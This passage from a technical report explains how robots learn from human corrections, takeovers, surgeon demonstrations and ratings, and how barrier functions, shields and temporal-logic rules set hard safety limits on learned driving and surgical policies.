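Suppose the push raises the cone feature by 1 and the puddle feature by 0.8, and the passenger says "stay away from the cone". For the cone, μ is 2, σ² is 0.1 and Λ is 1, so its weight rises by 2.1 / 1.1, or 1.91. For the puddle, μ is 0, σ² is 10 and Λ is 100, so its weight rises by 8 / 1,001, or 0.008. A method that used the push alone, with Λ at 1, would have raised the weights by 1 and 0.8. If the passenger had only said "be careful", μ for the cone might be 0.5 and σ² might be 10. The cone's weight would then rise by 0.95, close to the rise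 of 1 from the push alone.

Abi Nader and colleagues report that QuickLAP reduced reward error, which measures how far the learned weights are from the true ones, ignoring their overall scale, by over 70%. This is consistent with their results on a simulated road with a cone and a puddle, where the error was 0.076 with QuickLAP and 0.594 with pushes alone. A version that used remarks only to select which weights a push could change had an error of 0.303. In a simulated robot-arm task, QuickLAP reduced the error by less, about 56% compared with pushes alone. A version that updated the weights from language alone did about as well as QuickLAP in these simulations, although its language model still received a description of the push.

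In a test of QuickLAP, fifteen non-experts corrected a simulated car by steering and speaking. QuickLAP learned more accurately than the language-only or push-only method, and participants ranked it above both. They found it more understandable and collaborative than the push-only method, but not significantly easier to use or more predictable. Their feedback could be contradictory, as when one participant said "stay away" while steering towards the obstacle, but QuickLAP avoided learning the wrong lesson. However, participants were shown the behaviour to teach, so the study measured how well they could convey a given goal, which may differ from their own preferences.

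Processing a remark took roughly 3 to 6 seconds in the studies. At 50 kilometres an hour, a car travels about 40 to 80 metres in that time. Remarks processed this slowly can therefore improve later driving but can't help in an emergency.

### What takeovers do not reveal

Drivers often take over for reasons other than an error by the car. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, collected 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers using driver assistance. They analysed only 6,206, leaving out unclear cases and those in which the driver was turning, changing lanes or stopping at a light. An algorithm that treated all 16,446 as corrections would mislabel many planned manoeuvres. Before training on a takeover, engineers should check the video and the route, or ask the driver for a short spoken reason.

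Takeovers can also come late, and the driving that follows can still be dangerous. Wang and Zhou examined 2,031 cases in which the car was closing on the vehicle ahead when the system disengaged. They measured time to collision, which is the gap divided by the closing speed. In 78.5% of cases, the minimum time to collision was lower in the five seconds after disengagement than in the five seconds before. The first seconds after a takeover are therefore doubtful examples to copy, although the drivers didn't necessarily react too slowly, since braking takes time to work. Engineers can wait until the time to collision has recovered before they treat the human's driving as a positive example. They should also record when the driver first touched the controls, because in 65.6% of takeovers with braking or steering, this happened before the system disengaged. Across all takeovers with braking or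 steering, the median lead was only 0.08 seconds, so correcting the timestamp won't fix a late decision.

Nervous or mistaken takeovers produce wrong labels. *Q-OIL* (2026) describes eight people supervising simulated robots, who tended to step in when progress stalled. The human action was better than the robot's in only 51.8% to 69.9% of corrections. Engineers can replay a sample of takeovers in simulation to see what the policy would have done without the takeover. They can also show experts both paths without revealing which one the human chose. If the policy's path was acceptable, the takeover should not count against the policy.

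If a driver doesn't take over, that is only weak evidence that they approve of what the car is doing. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) describes how drivers become complacent when they rely on partial automation. Suppose 5% of a car's manoeuvres are bad, and the driver stops 60% of those but also interrupts 1% of the good ones. About 24% of the takeovers would then be unnecessary, and 40% of the bad manoeuvres would enter the data as approved.

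*MILE* (2025) addresses this by modelling when and how people intervene. In a study with a real robot, it predicted interventions better than a neural network trained on earlier rounds. Engineers could use such a model to give less weight to the lack of an intervention when the person was unlikely to intervene anyway. They can also discard periods when the supervisor was looking away and have reviewers judge a random sample of uninterrupted driving. They can measure how often supervisors miss errors by planting known faults in a simulator and counting how many pass without a takeover.

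## Training a surgical robot from surgeons

Unlike a driver who takes over in time to prevent a crash, a surgeon who takes over from a robot after a bad cut has to repair the damage. Researchers therefore avoid letting surgical robots learn from their own mistakes on patients. The most advanced learned policies tested on real tissue mostly imitate recorded human actions.

### Why surgery relies on demonstrations

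Researchers need at least two attempts at the same task to collect a comparison. An untrained policy's attempts to clip an artery would be useless or dangerous, and a cut changes the tissue, so the robot can't try again from the same starting point. Demonstrations avoid both problems because a competent person controls the instruments. Robots that surgeons operate from a console, such as the da Vinci, also record the surgeon's movements as a by-product.

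Simulation is a weaker substitute for practice in surgery because soft tissue stretches and tears in ways that are hard to model. In *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution*, Yee, Oh and colleagues (2026) consider transfer from simulated to real deformable tissue unreliable. But they also cite a 2025 study by Long and colleagues in which policies trained by reinforcement learning in simulation held tissue aside, picked up gauze and placed clips in a live animal.

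Shahid and colleagues argue that the shortage of experts favours reinforcement learning, because large sets of expert recordings are hard to obtain and a simulator can supply as much practice as needed. However, the shortage also counts against reinforcement learning, because a reward that reflects surgical judgment has to be based on surgeons' judgments.

By late 2026, researchers had barely tested direct preference learning in surgery. Karimi and colleagues trained their electrocautery robot on rankings from a formula, and Liuchen and colleagues used pairwise preferences from an AI model for their simulated tasks. Surgeons compared camera views to evaluate the AffordView software, not to train it. No published study appears to have used surgeons' own comparisons to train a robot to cut, clip or sew.

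### A camera robot trained on ratings

The earliest substantial work on learning from surgeons' judgments concerns the camera. In keyhole surgery, an assistant usually holds it and has to anticipate where the surgeon will work next. Wagner, Bihlmaier and colleagues (2021), in *A learning robot for cognitive camera control in minimally invasive surgery*, trained a robot to do this job using a surgical expert's ratings of the view:

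- *Good*: the region of interest is in the centre of the picture, and the surgeon can work comfortably.
- *Neutral*: the region is in the picture but off centre, and the surgeon can still work.
- *Poor*: the region is outside the picture, and the surgeon can't work.

One surgeon first performed 20 rectal operations on a life-size model of the abdomen while a human assistant guided the camera. The surgeon later rated the recorded views. For each step of the operation, an algorithm then trained a random forest, a classifier that combines the votes of many decision trees, to predict the rating from the positions of the camera and instruments.

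During later operations, the robot used the classifier for the current step to rate possible camera positions, then planned a path to a better one. The classifiers therefore worked like a simple reward model. The expert rated the robot's views live on a mobile device, and the researchers retrained the classifiers with these ratings between series of operations.

The table shows three series with the same robot arm. The surgeon could also move the camera manually.

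| Source of the training data | Operations | Average duration | Good views | Poor views | Time under the robot's own control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human camera guidance | 5 | 1,704 s | 38.6% | 7.9% | 62.4% |
| Five operations with a simpler robot | 5 | 1,406 s | 49.4% | 4.1% | 85.4% |
| The arm's own ten earlier operations | 1 | 1,197 s | 56.2% | 2.8% | 85.1% |

With the human assistant, operations took 1,325 seconds on average once the surgeon was practised. Operations with the robot were faster than that only in the last series, which was a single operation. The fall in duration between the first two series was not statistically significant, and the surgeon may have become better at working with the robot, as Wagner and colleagues acknowledge.

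The clearest improvement was that the surgeon had to intervene less often. Switches to manual control fell from about 22 per operation in the first series to 10 in the second, though there were 14 in the last operation. The robot also began to zoom by itself. In the early operations the surgeon had to direct it to zoom, and classifiers trained on those recordings reproduced the movement.

Colan and colleagues describe the robot as adapting to surgeons' preferences, but the same surgeon performed every operation, so the study can't show whether the robot would adapt to another. The ratings came from a second expert, not the operating surgeon. A single rating also mixes several qualities, whereas surgeons answer separate questions about smoothness, anticipation and safety in the questionnaire from *Expert Consensus on Criteria for the Automated Assessment of Laparoscopic Camera Navigation*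 (2026).

Some newer camera robots learn by imitating people and let the surgeon say what the camera should do. Rodriguez, Mazza and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Conditioned Behavioral Cloning for Autonomous Endoscope Guidance*, recorded 235 demonstrations, about 40 minutes in all, on the same type of abdominal model. A single policy learned six behaviours that an operator could request by voice. In ten trials of each, it always succeeded at focusing on an area, giving an overview and stopping. It succeeded eight times each at finding an instrument's tip and following one, but only five times at levelling the horizon. The policy received only the current images, so it could not take account of where the camera had just been.

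*An Expertise Transfer Framework For Autonomous Surgical Assistance* reports autonomous camera guidance through complete soft-tissue operations in living bodies, with lower workload and better views than with human assistance. This system also learns from experts, by modeling where they look and how they choose camera movements.

### When the better view is not good enough

The most direct use of human comparisons on a medical robot so far is in bronchoscopy, where a doctor steers a thin, flexible camera through the airways. Where an airway divides, the doctor needs to see all the branches before choosing one. In *AirwayView*, Ng, Song and colleagues (2026) trained a robot to adjust the camera at these junctions and stop when the view was good enough.

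The policy learned from three kinds of data. It learned how to adjust the camera from an expert's movements. It also learned from 769 pairs of short image sequences, each labeled with which final view was better. The algorithm fitted a score to these labels using the Bradley–Terry loss. Reviewers also marked when a view was good enough to choose a branch.

The third kind of label adds information that comparisons leave out, because the better of two options may still be inadequate. A view can be better than the starting one and still cut off a branch. Similarly, the better of two surgical stitches may still leak.

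Ng and colleagues tested the robot in a model of the airways, at four junctions it had not seen in training. A physician who did not know which policy was in control judged the videos.

| Training | Successful trials |
|---|---|
| Original demonstrations, comparisons and sufficiency labels | 0 of 12 |
| With more demonstrations at the same junctions | 6 of 12 |
| With demonstrations at further junctions and varied starting views | 11 of 12 |
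| Human expert | 12 of 12 |

The gains can't have come from more comparisons, because the later rounds added only expert movements and sufficiency labels, while the set of 769 pairs stayed the same. The robot doesn't use the preference score to choose its movements, although training on the pairs may have improved the image features that the rest of the policy uses. Ng and colleagues did not test the policy without the comparisons, so it is unknown how much the comparisons helped. The study gives stronger support for collecting demonstrations that cover more situations.

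Corrections can also supply preferences. In *Coaching a Robotic Sonographer* (Raina, Balakuntala and colleagues, 2024), an ultrasound robot practised on models of the body by reinforcement learning, with a reward based on image quality. When an expert pushed the probe to a better place, the algorithm smoothly bent the planned trajectory around that point and treated the result as preferred to the original. It then adjusted the reward's weights so that the corrected trajectory scored higher. Coaching increased the learning rate by 25% and the number of high-quality images by 74.5%.

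### SRT-H and the gallbladder

The best-known surgical system trained by imitation is SRT-H (Hierarchical Surgical Robot Transformer). Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025) used it to control a da Vinci robot during part of a gallbladder removal on pig organs outside the body. The robot succeeded on all eight test gallbladders, none of which it had seen in training, without human intervention in its movements.

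The robot performed the clipping and cutting. It gripped the neck of the gallbladder, then placed three clips on the first of two tubes, usually the duct that carries bile, and cut it. It then did the same to the second tube, usually the artery. Including the return movements between steps, the robot performed 17 tasks. People reloaded the clips and changed the instruments.

The work did not include exposing the two tubes, which requires careful dissection, or separating the gallbladder from the liver. *ImitateCholec* (Hansen, Kim and colleagues, 2026), which describes the training recordings, reports that people had already dissected the tissue until both tubes were clearly visible. They also excluded about 10% of the organs because of unusual anatomy, such as an artery that crossed the duct. The training data therefore largely left out the most dangerous judgment in this operation, which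 is deciding which tube is which when the anatomy is unclear.

#### Two policies and a correction flag

SRT-H divides the work between two policies. According to *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips*, a summary of the study, the high-level policy processes the five latest camera frames every three seconds. It produces three outputs:

1. A task instruction, such as placing the second clip on the left tube.
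2. A corrective instruction, such as moving the right arm to the right.
3. A flag for whether the robot needs a correction.

The low-level policy receives the corrective instruction if the flag is on and the task instruction otherwise. It combines the instruction with images from the main camera and from cameras on the instruments, then generates about two seconds of arm movement. Because the instructions are in ordinary language, a person can also replace them by speaking.

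The two levels matter because errors accumulate over a long procedure. If each of the 17 tasks succeeded 97% of the time, independently of the others, the robot would complete the whole sequence only about 60% of the time. If the robot could also recover from 80% of its failures, the success rate per task would rise to 99.4%, and the robot would complete about 90% of sequences.

To teach recovery, the demonstrators deliberately put the robot in bad positions, for example by missing a grasp, and then showed how to continue. The training data had 13,188 standard demonstrations and 5,155 recoveries, from 34 pig gallbladders. These recoveries serve the same purpose as drivers' takeovers, but the demonstrators chose the errors in advance instead of waiting for the policy to make them.

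That is an average of about 540 demonstrations per gallbladder, which was possible because most of them did no permanent damage. The demonstrators used clips that didn't lock and stopped the scissors before they closed, except in the last repetition, when they locked the clip or made the cut. The researchers edited the recorded movements of the unfinished cuts so that the scissors appeared to close. The repetitions teach precise movement, but they show the anatomy of only 34 animals.

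The recordings total about 20 hours, not counting preparing the tissue and resetting the instruments. The average demonstration lasted about four seconds. If each comparison took 30 seconds, people could have made about 2,400 of them in 20 hours.

#### What the tests found

In the tests, the robot made mistakes and corrected them. In one case, the clip applier was about to close on both tubes, and the high-level policy gave instructions that moved it to only one. The high-level policy correctly predicted the task 97% of the time and whether a correction was needed 95% of the time. It chose the right correction from 18 options 70% of the time, which was evidently enough for the robot to recover after further instructions.

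The project page for *SRT-H* (2025) describes four ablations, which are tests that remove one part of a system to see what it contributes. Kim and colleagues compared success, duration and recovery after removing each of these:

- the corrective instructions
- the cameras on the instruments
- a later round of training that refined the language instructions, using a version of DAgger
- the division into two policies, leaving one policy that controlled the arms directly

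The researchers conclude that the two-level design improved the robot's ability to recover from poor positions. The comparison shows the effect of the design more clearly than the eight successes do, because a single policy might also have succeeded on well-prepared tissue.

In a preliminary comparison, the robot moved its instruments less than an expert surgeon did, and more smoothly, but took about 41% longer. The organs did not bleed or move with breathing. Eight successes are too few to rule out a substantial failure rate.

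*SutureBot* (2025) describes SRT-H's tasks, such as clipping, as requiring notably less dexterity than suturing, and calls the complete autonomous suturing process unsolved. *Imitation Learning for Robot Assistance in Open Surgery* (2026) still relies on imitation for a simpler task. It tests general-purpose imitation policies on suture following, the assistant's job of managing the surgeon's thread.

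### From hand-held instruments to live rabbits

Most keyhole surgery is done without a robot. Yee and colleagues cite a sample of US hospital admissions from 2012 to 2019 in which surgeons used hand-held instruments for about three quarters of keyhole abdominal operations. The surgical camera records video of these operations but not the instruments' exact movements. Yee and colleagues built a small sensor unit to capture those movements, then used the recordings to train a robot to remove a rabbit's appendix.

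The unit clips onto the shaft of an ordinary instrument, outside the body. An instrument that passes through a fixed port can tilt in two directions, rotate about its own axis and slide in or out, so four measurements determine its position. A motion sensor measures the three angles. A light-based distance sensor measures how far the unit is from the port, and the insertion depth is

depth = distance from the unit to the tip − distance from the unit to the port.

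A magnetic sensor on the handle measures how far the jaws are open.

The sensors have different delays. In the first version, depth readings arrived about a third of a second later than angle readings, so the data combined the instrument's current angle with an earlier depth. Yee and colleagues measured each delay by attaching the instrument to a robot arm whose position they knew, then shifted each signal to match. This reduced the depth error during movement from 2.69 to 1.36 millimetres.

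#### Why the best copy was not the safest policy

The researchers first recorded 533 demonstrations on two dead rabbits and used them to train 31 policy designs. The designs differed in the network that processed the images, how much of that network was trainable, and how often the policy made a new plan. Each design then ran 16 times in a simulator modelled on the same tissue. An attempt succeeded if the robot lifted the appendix, reached the cutting site and closed its jaws on the tissue. It failed if an instrument pushed more than 10 millimetres away from its port, which could injure the abdominal wall in a real animal.

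The table compares designs that used DINOv3, a large image network already trained on general images, with one that used the smaller ResNet-18. The offline error measures how far the predicted movements were from the movements in recordings not used for training.

| Image network | Offline error | Attempts with a port failure | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3, unchanged | 0.152 | 6% | 44% |
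| DINOv3, last layer block retrained | 0.148 | 19% | 81% |
| DINOv3, last two blocks retrained | 0.146 | 19% | 50% |
| DINOv3, last three blocks retrained | 0.143 | 56% | 38% |
| DINOv3, last four blocks retrained | 0.142 | 69% | 31% |
| ResNet-18 | 0.145 | 88% | 12% |

As more of DINOv3 was retrained, the policy copied the recordings more accurately but failed more often at the port. The offline error measures copying accuracy only in situations that the surgeons reached. One likely explanation is that the more flexible networks fitted details of the recordings that didn't help once the robot drifted away from the recorded situations.

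The same problem appeared without the timing correction. The chosen design's offline error improved from 0.148 to 0.138, but its success rate fell from 81% to 19%. A policy can accurately predict badly synchronised movements and still fail when it carries them out.

Port failures alone were also a poor basis for choosing a policy, since a robot that never moves has no port failures. Yee and colleagues therefore chose the design with the most successful attempts. Its 81% success rate over 16 attempts probably overstates its performance somewhat, because the best of 31 designs is likely to have been lucky. The design then ran on a real robot with a dead rabbit for about 18 minutes and had no port failures.

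#### The live operations

For the live operations, the researchers trained the chosen design from scratch on 849 demonstrations from four live rabbits, about 135 minutes in total. Surgeons rehearsed the cut several times in each animal without electric current, then made it once with current.

Pretraining on the dead tissue made almost no difference once all 849 demonstrations were available. Yee and colleagues conclude that a policy for live tissue needs demonstrations on live tissue. This is plausible, but their comparison relied on offline error and other checks on recorded data, and their own simulator results show that offline error can be misleading.

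The policy then operated on four other live rabbits on a single day. The surgeon placed the instruments, handed over control and could take it back at any time. The surgeon also pressed a key to tell the policy which of four phases it was in: approaching with the grasper, lifting, approaching with the cutting instrument, or cutting. Software was supposed to recognise the phase from the video, but it agreed with the surgeon only 24.6% of the time.

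| | Rabbit 1 | Rabbit 2 | Rabbit 3 | Rabbit 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot completed the removal | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Time under the policy's control | 34.2 s | 16.8 s | 14.7 s | None |
| Time applying current | 4.6 s | 3.0 s | 3.2 s | None |
| Largest deviation at the port | 0.20 mm | 0.21 mm | 0.84 mm | None |

For the fourth rabbit, the robot's left arm started near the limits of its joints. The controller aborted the run before the policy could act, and the team finished the operation by hand. The policy therefore succeeded in all three rabbits in which it moved the instruments, while the whole system succeeded in three of four. All four rabbits survived the week of observation with no obvious abnormality.

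As far as Yee and colleagues know, this was the first time a learned policy had used electrosurgery in a living animal. The study brings imitation closer to real surgery than SRT-H does, because the robot cut living tissue with heat. SRT-H, however, chose its own next step through a much longer sequence, and neither robot has shown both abilities.

### What the robot inherits

A policy trained to imitate people is limited by who they were and what they recorded. SRT-H learned from two research assistants whom a surgical resident had trained. One of them, who was not a surgeon, recorded about 94% of the demonstrations, so SRT-H's technique is largely that person's version of what the resident taught.

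Imitation also works poorly when experts disagree. Suppose half the surgeons in a dataset grip tissue 5 millimetres to the left of a vessel and half grip it 5 millimetres to the right. A policy trained to minimise the squared error will grip at the average position, which is on the vessel. Diffusion policies, which Yee and colleagues used, can avoid this by turning random noise into a complete movement that resembles one technique or the other. But they tend to produce each technique about as often as it appears in the recordings, even if surgeons consider the rarer one better.

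Comparisons could change these proportions. Suppose an imitation policy uses technique A 70% of the time and technique B 30% of the time, and a reward fitted to surgeons' comparisons scores B two points higher than A. With the penalty strength β set to 1, the formula for preference training multiplies the odds of B by exp(2), or about 7.4, so the policy would then use B about 76% of the time. The policy already uses both techniques, so it doesn't need trial and error on a patient.

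Another promising use is having surgeons rank ways to recover from a mistake. After a clip applier misses, the robot could shift it slightly or withdraw and start again. A demonstration shows one recovery but not whether surgeons would prefer another. The non-locking clips used to train SRT-H would let a robot try both recoveries on the same tissue, from nearly the same starting point. Surgeons could then compare the two complete attempts.

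A robot can't make the same real cut twice, so for irreversible steps, a method that doesn't need paired examples, such as Kahneman–Tversky optimisation, may be more practical. *Preference Aligned Visuomotor Diffusion Policies for Deformable Object Manipulation* (2026), which deals with soft objects outside surgery, notes that this method also needs less data.

Comparisons could also help a robot adapt to an individual surgeon. The camera is the natural place to start, because surgeons differ in how close a view they like and can see the result immediately. Wagner and colleagues hope to train the robot directly on the surgeon's manual corrections, so that a second expert would not have to rate every view. As with drivers' takeovers, engineers would need to record the reason for each correction, because a surgeon looking for a source of bleeding may want a view that would be wrong for the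 rest of the operation.

Surgeons would need more than video to judge suturing, because a join between two pieces of bowel can look neat and still leak days later. Researchers working on tissue outside the body could fill each joined bowel with fluid, measure the pressure at which it leaks, and show surgeons the results before asking which join they prefer.

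## Adding safety limits that learned preferences cannot override

Suppose a car's learned reward subtracts 1 point for each second of delay and 10,000 points for a collision. Saving 10 seconds is then worth any added collision risk below 1 in 1,000. Raising the penalty to a million points lowers that threshold to 1 in 100,000, but no finite penalty brings it to zero. A surgical robot's learned reward may lack such a penalty, because surgeons who watch a smooth stitch may prefer it without seeing how close the needle came to an artery.

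Preference training can make dangerous actions rarer, but it doesn't rule them out. *NeurRAFT* (Tian, Liu and colleagues, 2026) ranked a robot arm's planned paths by their distance from obstacles, then used direct preference optimisation to make paths with more clearance more likely. In the ideal case, this training multiplies each path's probability by a factor that is never zero, so every path the reference policy could produce remains possible.

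Engineers have four main ways to set firmer limits.

| Method | What it guarantees | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Constrained reinforcement learning | Average harm stays below a set amount | Training has found a policy that meets the bound, and real conditions match those in training |
| Control barrier functions | The machine never crosses a boundary | The machine measures its distance correctly and can always slow down in time |
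| Shields | Every executed action passes a safety check | The check uses an accurate model, and an allowed action always exists |
| Weighted signal temporal logic | A trajectory that breaks a rule never outscores one that follows them all | Experts have written the right rules, and software can measure what they refer to |

### Limiting average harm

Constrained reinforcement learning keeps harm out of the reward and measures it as a separate cost *C*. The algorithm looks for the policy that maximises

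average *R*(τ), subject to average *C*(τ) ≤ *d*,

where *d* is the most harm that engineers will accept on average. A common approach combines the two parts in a Lagrangian:

*L*(π, λ) = average *R*(τ) − λ × [average *C*(τ) − *d*], with λ ≥ 0.

The algorithm alternates between two steps. It improves the policy with λ fixed, then raises λ if the average cost is above *d* and lowers it if the cost is below. λ sets how heavily harm is penalized, and the algorithm adjusts it until the bound holds. Engineers no longer have to guess how many points to deduct for a collision, but they do have to choose *d*.

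A limit on the average cost can still allow a disaster in a single operation. Suppose the cost is the time a robot's blade spends inside a no-cut zone, and the limit *d* is 0.1 seconds per operation. A policy that stays out of the zone in 99 operations and cuts inside it for 10 seconds in the hundredth meets the limit exactly, as does a policy that touches the edge of the zone for 0.1 seconds every time.

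Engineers could instead count any entry as a cost of 1 and set *d* close to zero, but rare events are hard to measure. If a car collides once in 10,000 trips and the algorithm estimates the cost from 1,000 simulated trips, about 90% of such estimates will include no collisions, and the algorithm will then lower λ. The bound also applies only to the finished policy, and the car may have collided many times during training. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore uses limits that operate while a simulated car is driving.

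### Slowing down near a boundary

A control barrier function *h* is positive in the safe region and zero at its edge. For an instrument at distance *D* from a blood vessel, with a limit of 2 millimetres, *h* = *D* − 2. The robot may carry out only commands that satisfy

rate of change of *h* ≥ −γ*h*,

where γ sets how quickly the instrument may use up its remaining margin. Let γ be 1 per second. At 5 millimetres from the vessel, *h* is 3, so the instrument may approach at up to 3 millimetres a second. At 2.5 millimetres, *h* is 0.5 and the top speed is 0.5 millimetres a second. An instrument that always approaches at the highest allowed speed is 3.1 millimetres from the vessel after one second and 2.15 after three. It gets ever closer to the limit but never reaches it.

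A program called a safety filter applies this condition to a learned policy. According to *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026), the filter changes each command as little as necessary. If the policy commands 4 millimetres a second towards the vessel and 2 sideways at a distance of 5 millimetres, the filter cuts the speed towards the vessel to 3 and leaves the sideways speed unchanged. The calculation doesn't use the policy's reward, so a high reward can't raise the permitted approach speed.

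The guarantee depends on accurate measurements. If the camera places the vessel 1 millimetre too far away, the instrument may come within 1 millimetre of it. Engineers can allow for known errors. If the instrument's real speed may differ from the commanded speed by 0.5 millimetres a second, they can subtract that amount from the speed limit. The top speed then falls to 2.5 millimetres a second when the instrument is 5 millimetres from the vessel, and to zero when it is 2.5 millimetres away.

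Hu, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *SSP*, built a filter of this kind for surgical robots. They trained a network on demonstrations to predict how the robot moves, measured the network's largest errors, and tightened the barrier condition to allow for them. A second barrier kept the robot close to positions in the demonstrations, where the predictions were more reliable. They tested the filter in simulation on three kinds of policy, with 60 attempts at each task. In the task below, the robot had to pick up a needle without entering a cylindrical no-go zone.

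| Policy | Entered the zone, without → with filter | Finished without entering, without → with filter |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning guided by demonstrations | 98% → 0% | 0% → 87% |
| Imitation | 100% → 5% | 0% → 12% |
| Hand-written path follower | 100% → 0% | 0% → 88% |

With the filter, the imitation policy stayed out of the zone but failed to finish the task in 83% of attempts. The filter may have pushed the robot into positions where the policy had no useful example to copy. Across the four tasks and two zone shapes, the filtered reinforcement-learning policy never entered a zone, but the filtered imitation policy entered one in up to 18% of attempts. Hu and colleagues prove that a robot that starts safe stays safe if the prediction errors remain within the measured bounds. The imitation policy's entries into the zones suggest that the simulated robot did not always meet these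 conditions.

They also tested the reinforcement-learning policy on a real da Vinci Research Kit, a research version of the surgical robot. The policy entered the zone in all ten trials without the filter and in none of the ten with it. With so few trials, the true rate of entry with the filter could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. The researchers told the robot where each zone was, but in a patient it would have to find the vessel itself.

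Barriers can limit a robot's motion during a stitch as well as its distance to a vessel. *Safe Uncertainty-Aware Learning of Robotic Suturing* (2025) uses a barrier to keep the robot inside an egg-shaped region once a stitch begins, so that it can't pull the needle violently enough to tear tissue. The barrier backs up a check for situations unlike those in training.

### Replacing a forbidden action

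A shield checks each proposed action and replaces any that fails with one known to be allowed. One version, model predictive shielding, simulates the proposed action followed by an emergency stop. If that sequence is safe, the machine carries out the action. Otherwise, it starts the emergency stop that the shield checked one step earlier.

Suppose a car travels at 10 metres a second, needs 10 metres to stop, and has 11.5 metres before a parked van. Its policy proposes continuing at that speed for another tenth of a second, which would leave 10.5 metres, so the shield allows it. The next tenth would leave only 9.5 metres, so the shield brakes while the car still has room to stop. If the car starts with a safe stop available and the model is correct, this rule ensures that it always has one.

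According to *A Universal Policy Wrapper With Guarantees* (2026), shields and similar methods need either a monitor and a certified backup controller, or a model of the system and a formal definition of safety. Either set of requirements is harder to meet when hazards move unpredictably. In *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (2026), a shield on a robot arm reduced the share of attempts with a collision from 66% to 27%, a large improvement but not a guarantee of safety.

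### When no allowed command remains

A barrier can permit a speed from which the machine can't stop in time. If a car is 20 metres from an obstacle, with a minimum distance of 2 metres and γ at 1 per second, the barrier allows it to approach at 18 m/s. To keep meeting the condition, the car would then have to slow down at 18 m/s². If its brakes can manage only 6 m/s², no available command satisfies the barrier and the safety guarantee is lost.

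Xu, Sayed and Alrifaee (2026), in *Safeguarding Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles*, tested ten policies that collided often in simulated traffic at a roundabout and a junction. Without a filter, the cars had 1.39 collisions per kilometre. With five barrier filters that looked only one step ahead, the rate was between 0.25 and 1.22. Every collision that occurred with a filter followed a step at which no command met the filter's safety condition.

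Their own filter simulates every vehicle braking to a standstill and takes *B*, the smallest safety margin anywhere along that stop. It then requires

*B* after the next step ≥ (1 − *k*) × *B* now,

with *k* between 0 and 1. If the smallest margin is 2 metres and *k* is 0.5, the next command must leave at least 1 metre. Because the calculation already includes a complete stop, braking is always an allowed choice. This filter had no collisions in 60 runs. Model predictive shielding had none either, but it switched a vehicle to emergency braking about 66 times per 1,000 vehicle steps, compared with about 3 for the new filter.

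A filter alone leaves the policy unchanged, so an unsafe policy keeps producing unsafe commands. Xu and colleagues therefore trained the policies further with the filter running and subtracted reward whenever the filter intervened. No collisions occurred during this training, and afterwards the policies had 0.04 collisions per kilometre without the filter, down from 0.89.

The same study shows why a safety limit can't replace preferences. The researchers replaced 1,264 recorded drivers at a German roundabout with filtered policies. None of the cars collided, and they finished their routes in a median of 10.3 seconds, compared with 12.0 for the human drivers. But the policies were as likely as not to enter ahead of a car only 1.4 seconds away, while human drivers were as likely as not to enter when the gap was 3.9 seconds. The filter had no rule about right of way, and in one case a car already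 on the roundabout had to brake from 8.8 to about 3 metres a second. The ride was also about four times as jerky as human driving. The guarantee depended on every vehicle cooperating and sharing its route, and there were no pedestrians or cyclists.

### A filter on a driving policy

Patiño Idarraga, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards*, added a filter to TFv6, a policy that learned to drive by imitation. Five written rules cover obstacles on the planned path, speed limits, red lights, pedestrians and steering at speed. The obstacle rule uses a version of the safe-distance formula. For a red light, the filter calculates the highest speed from which the car can still stop:

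*v* = √(2 × braking rate × distance).

With braking of 4 m/s² and 20 metres to the line, the car can stop in time from a speed of at most 12.6 metres a second, or about 46 kilometres an hour. If the policy's command breaks any of the five rules, the filter substitutes the nearest command that satisfies them all.

The researchers tested the filter in CARLA on 100 pairs of short routes, each driven three times. Both routes in a pair contained the same hazard, but one used familiar objects and the other unfamiliar ones.

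| Share of routes | Without filter | With filter |
|---|---|---|
| Success, familiar objects | 93.3% | 92.3% |
| Success, unfamiliar objects | 70.7% | 81.3% |
| Hit a pedestrian | 6.3% | 3.0% |
| Hit part of the road layout | 15.0% | 7.7% |
| Hit another vehicle | 4.7% | 3.3% |
| Drove too slowly | 72.3% | 92.0% |

The filter helped most where the policy was least reliable, but it did not eliminate collisions. The success rates without the filter come from a public leaderboard, so small differences between test runs may explain part of the change. The filter also made the car slower, and more routes ran out of time.

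The survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) finds that most published work on policies that go directly from sensor data to a driving plan reports measured improvements in safety but no formal guarantee.

### Learning preferences only among permitted actions

Some drivers prefer to roll slowly past a stop sign, which is illegal. In *A Safe Preference Learning Approach for Personalization with Applications to Autonomous Vehicles*, Karagulle, Aréchiga and colleagues (2023) developed a way to learn a driver's style without learning this habit. Their method uses signal temporal logic, which measures how well a trajectory follows a rule. The measure, called robustness, is positive if the trajectory complies and negative if it doesn't. When two rules must both hold, the overall robustness is the lower of the two values.

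The weighted version multiplies each value by a positive weight first:

score = min(*w*₁ρ₁, *w*₂ρ₂),

where ρ₁ and ρ₂ are the robustness values. Suppose a car must stay at least 1 metre from a cyclist and below 14 metres a second. Path A has 0.5 metres of clearance and 4 metres a second to spare, and path B has 2 metres and 1 metre a second. With both weights at 1, A scores 0.5 and B scores 1. With weights of 4 and 0.5, A scores 2 and B scores 0.5, so the order reverses. A third path that exceeds the speed limit gets a negative score whatever the weights, because a positive weight can't change a value's sign. No amount of preference data can rank it above A or B.

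To learn the weights, Karagulle and colleagues tried 1,000 random sets and looked for the set that put the most pairs in the order a person had chosen. Eight people each compared 50 pairs of simulated trajectories at a stop sign, and eight did so at a pedestrian crossing. All the trajectories obeyed the rules. In a separate test based on one participant's answers, the researchers paired lawful trajectories at the stop sign with unlawful ones.

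| Method | Correct on new pairs, stop sign | Correct on new pairs, crossing | Ranked the lawful trajectory higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted temporal logic | 77.0% | 91.4% | 100% |
| Bradley–Terry model | 75.7% | 88.4% | 40% |
| Support vector machine, a standard classifier | 76.7% | 88.7% | 31% |

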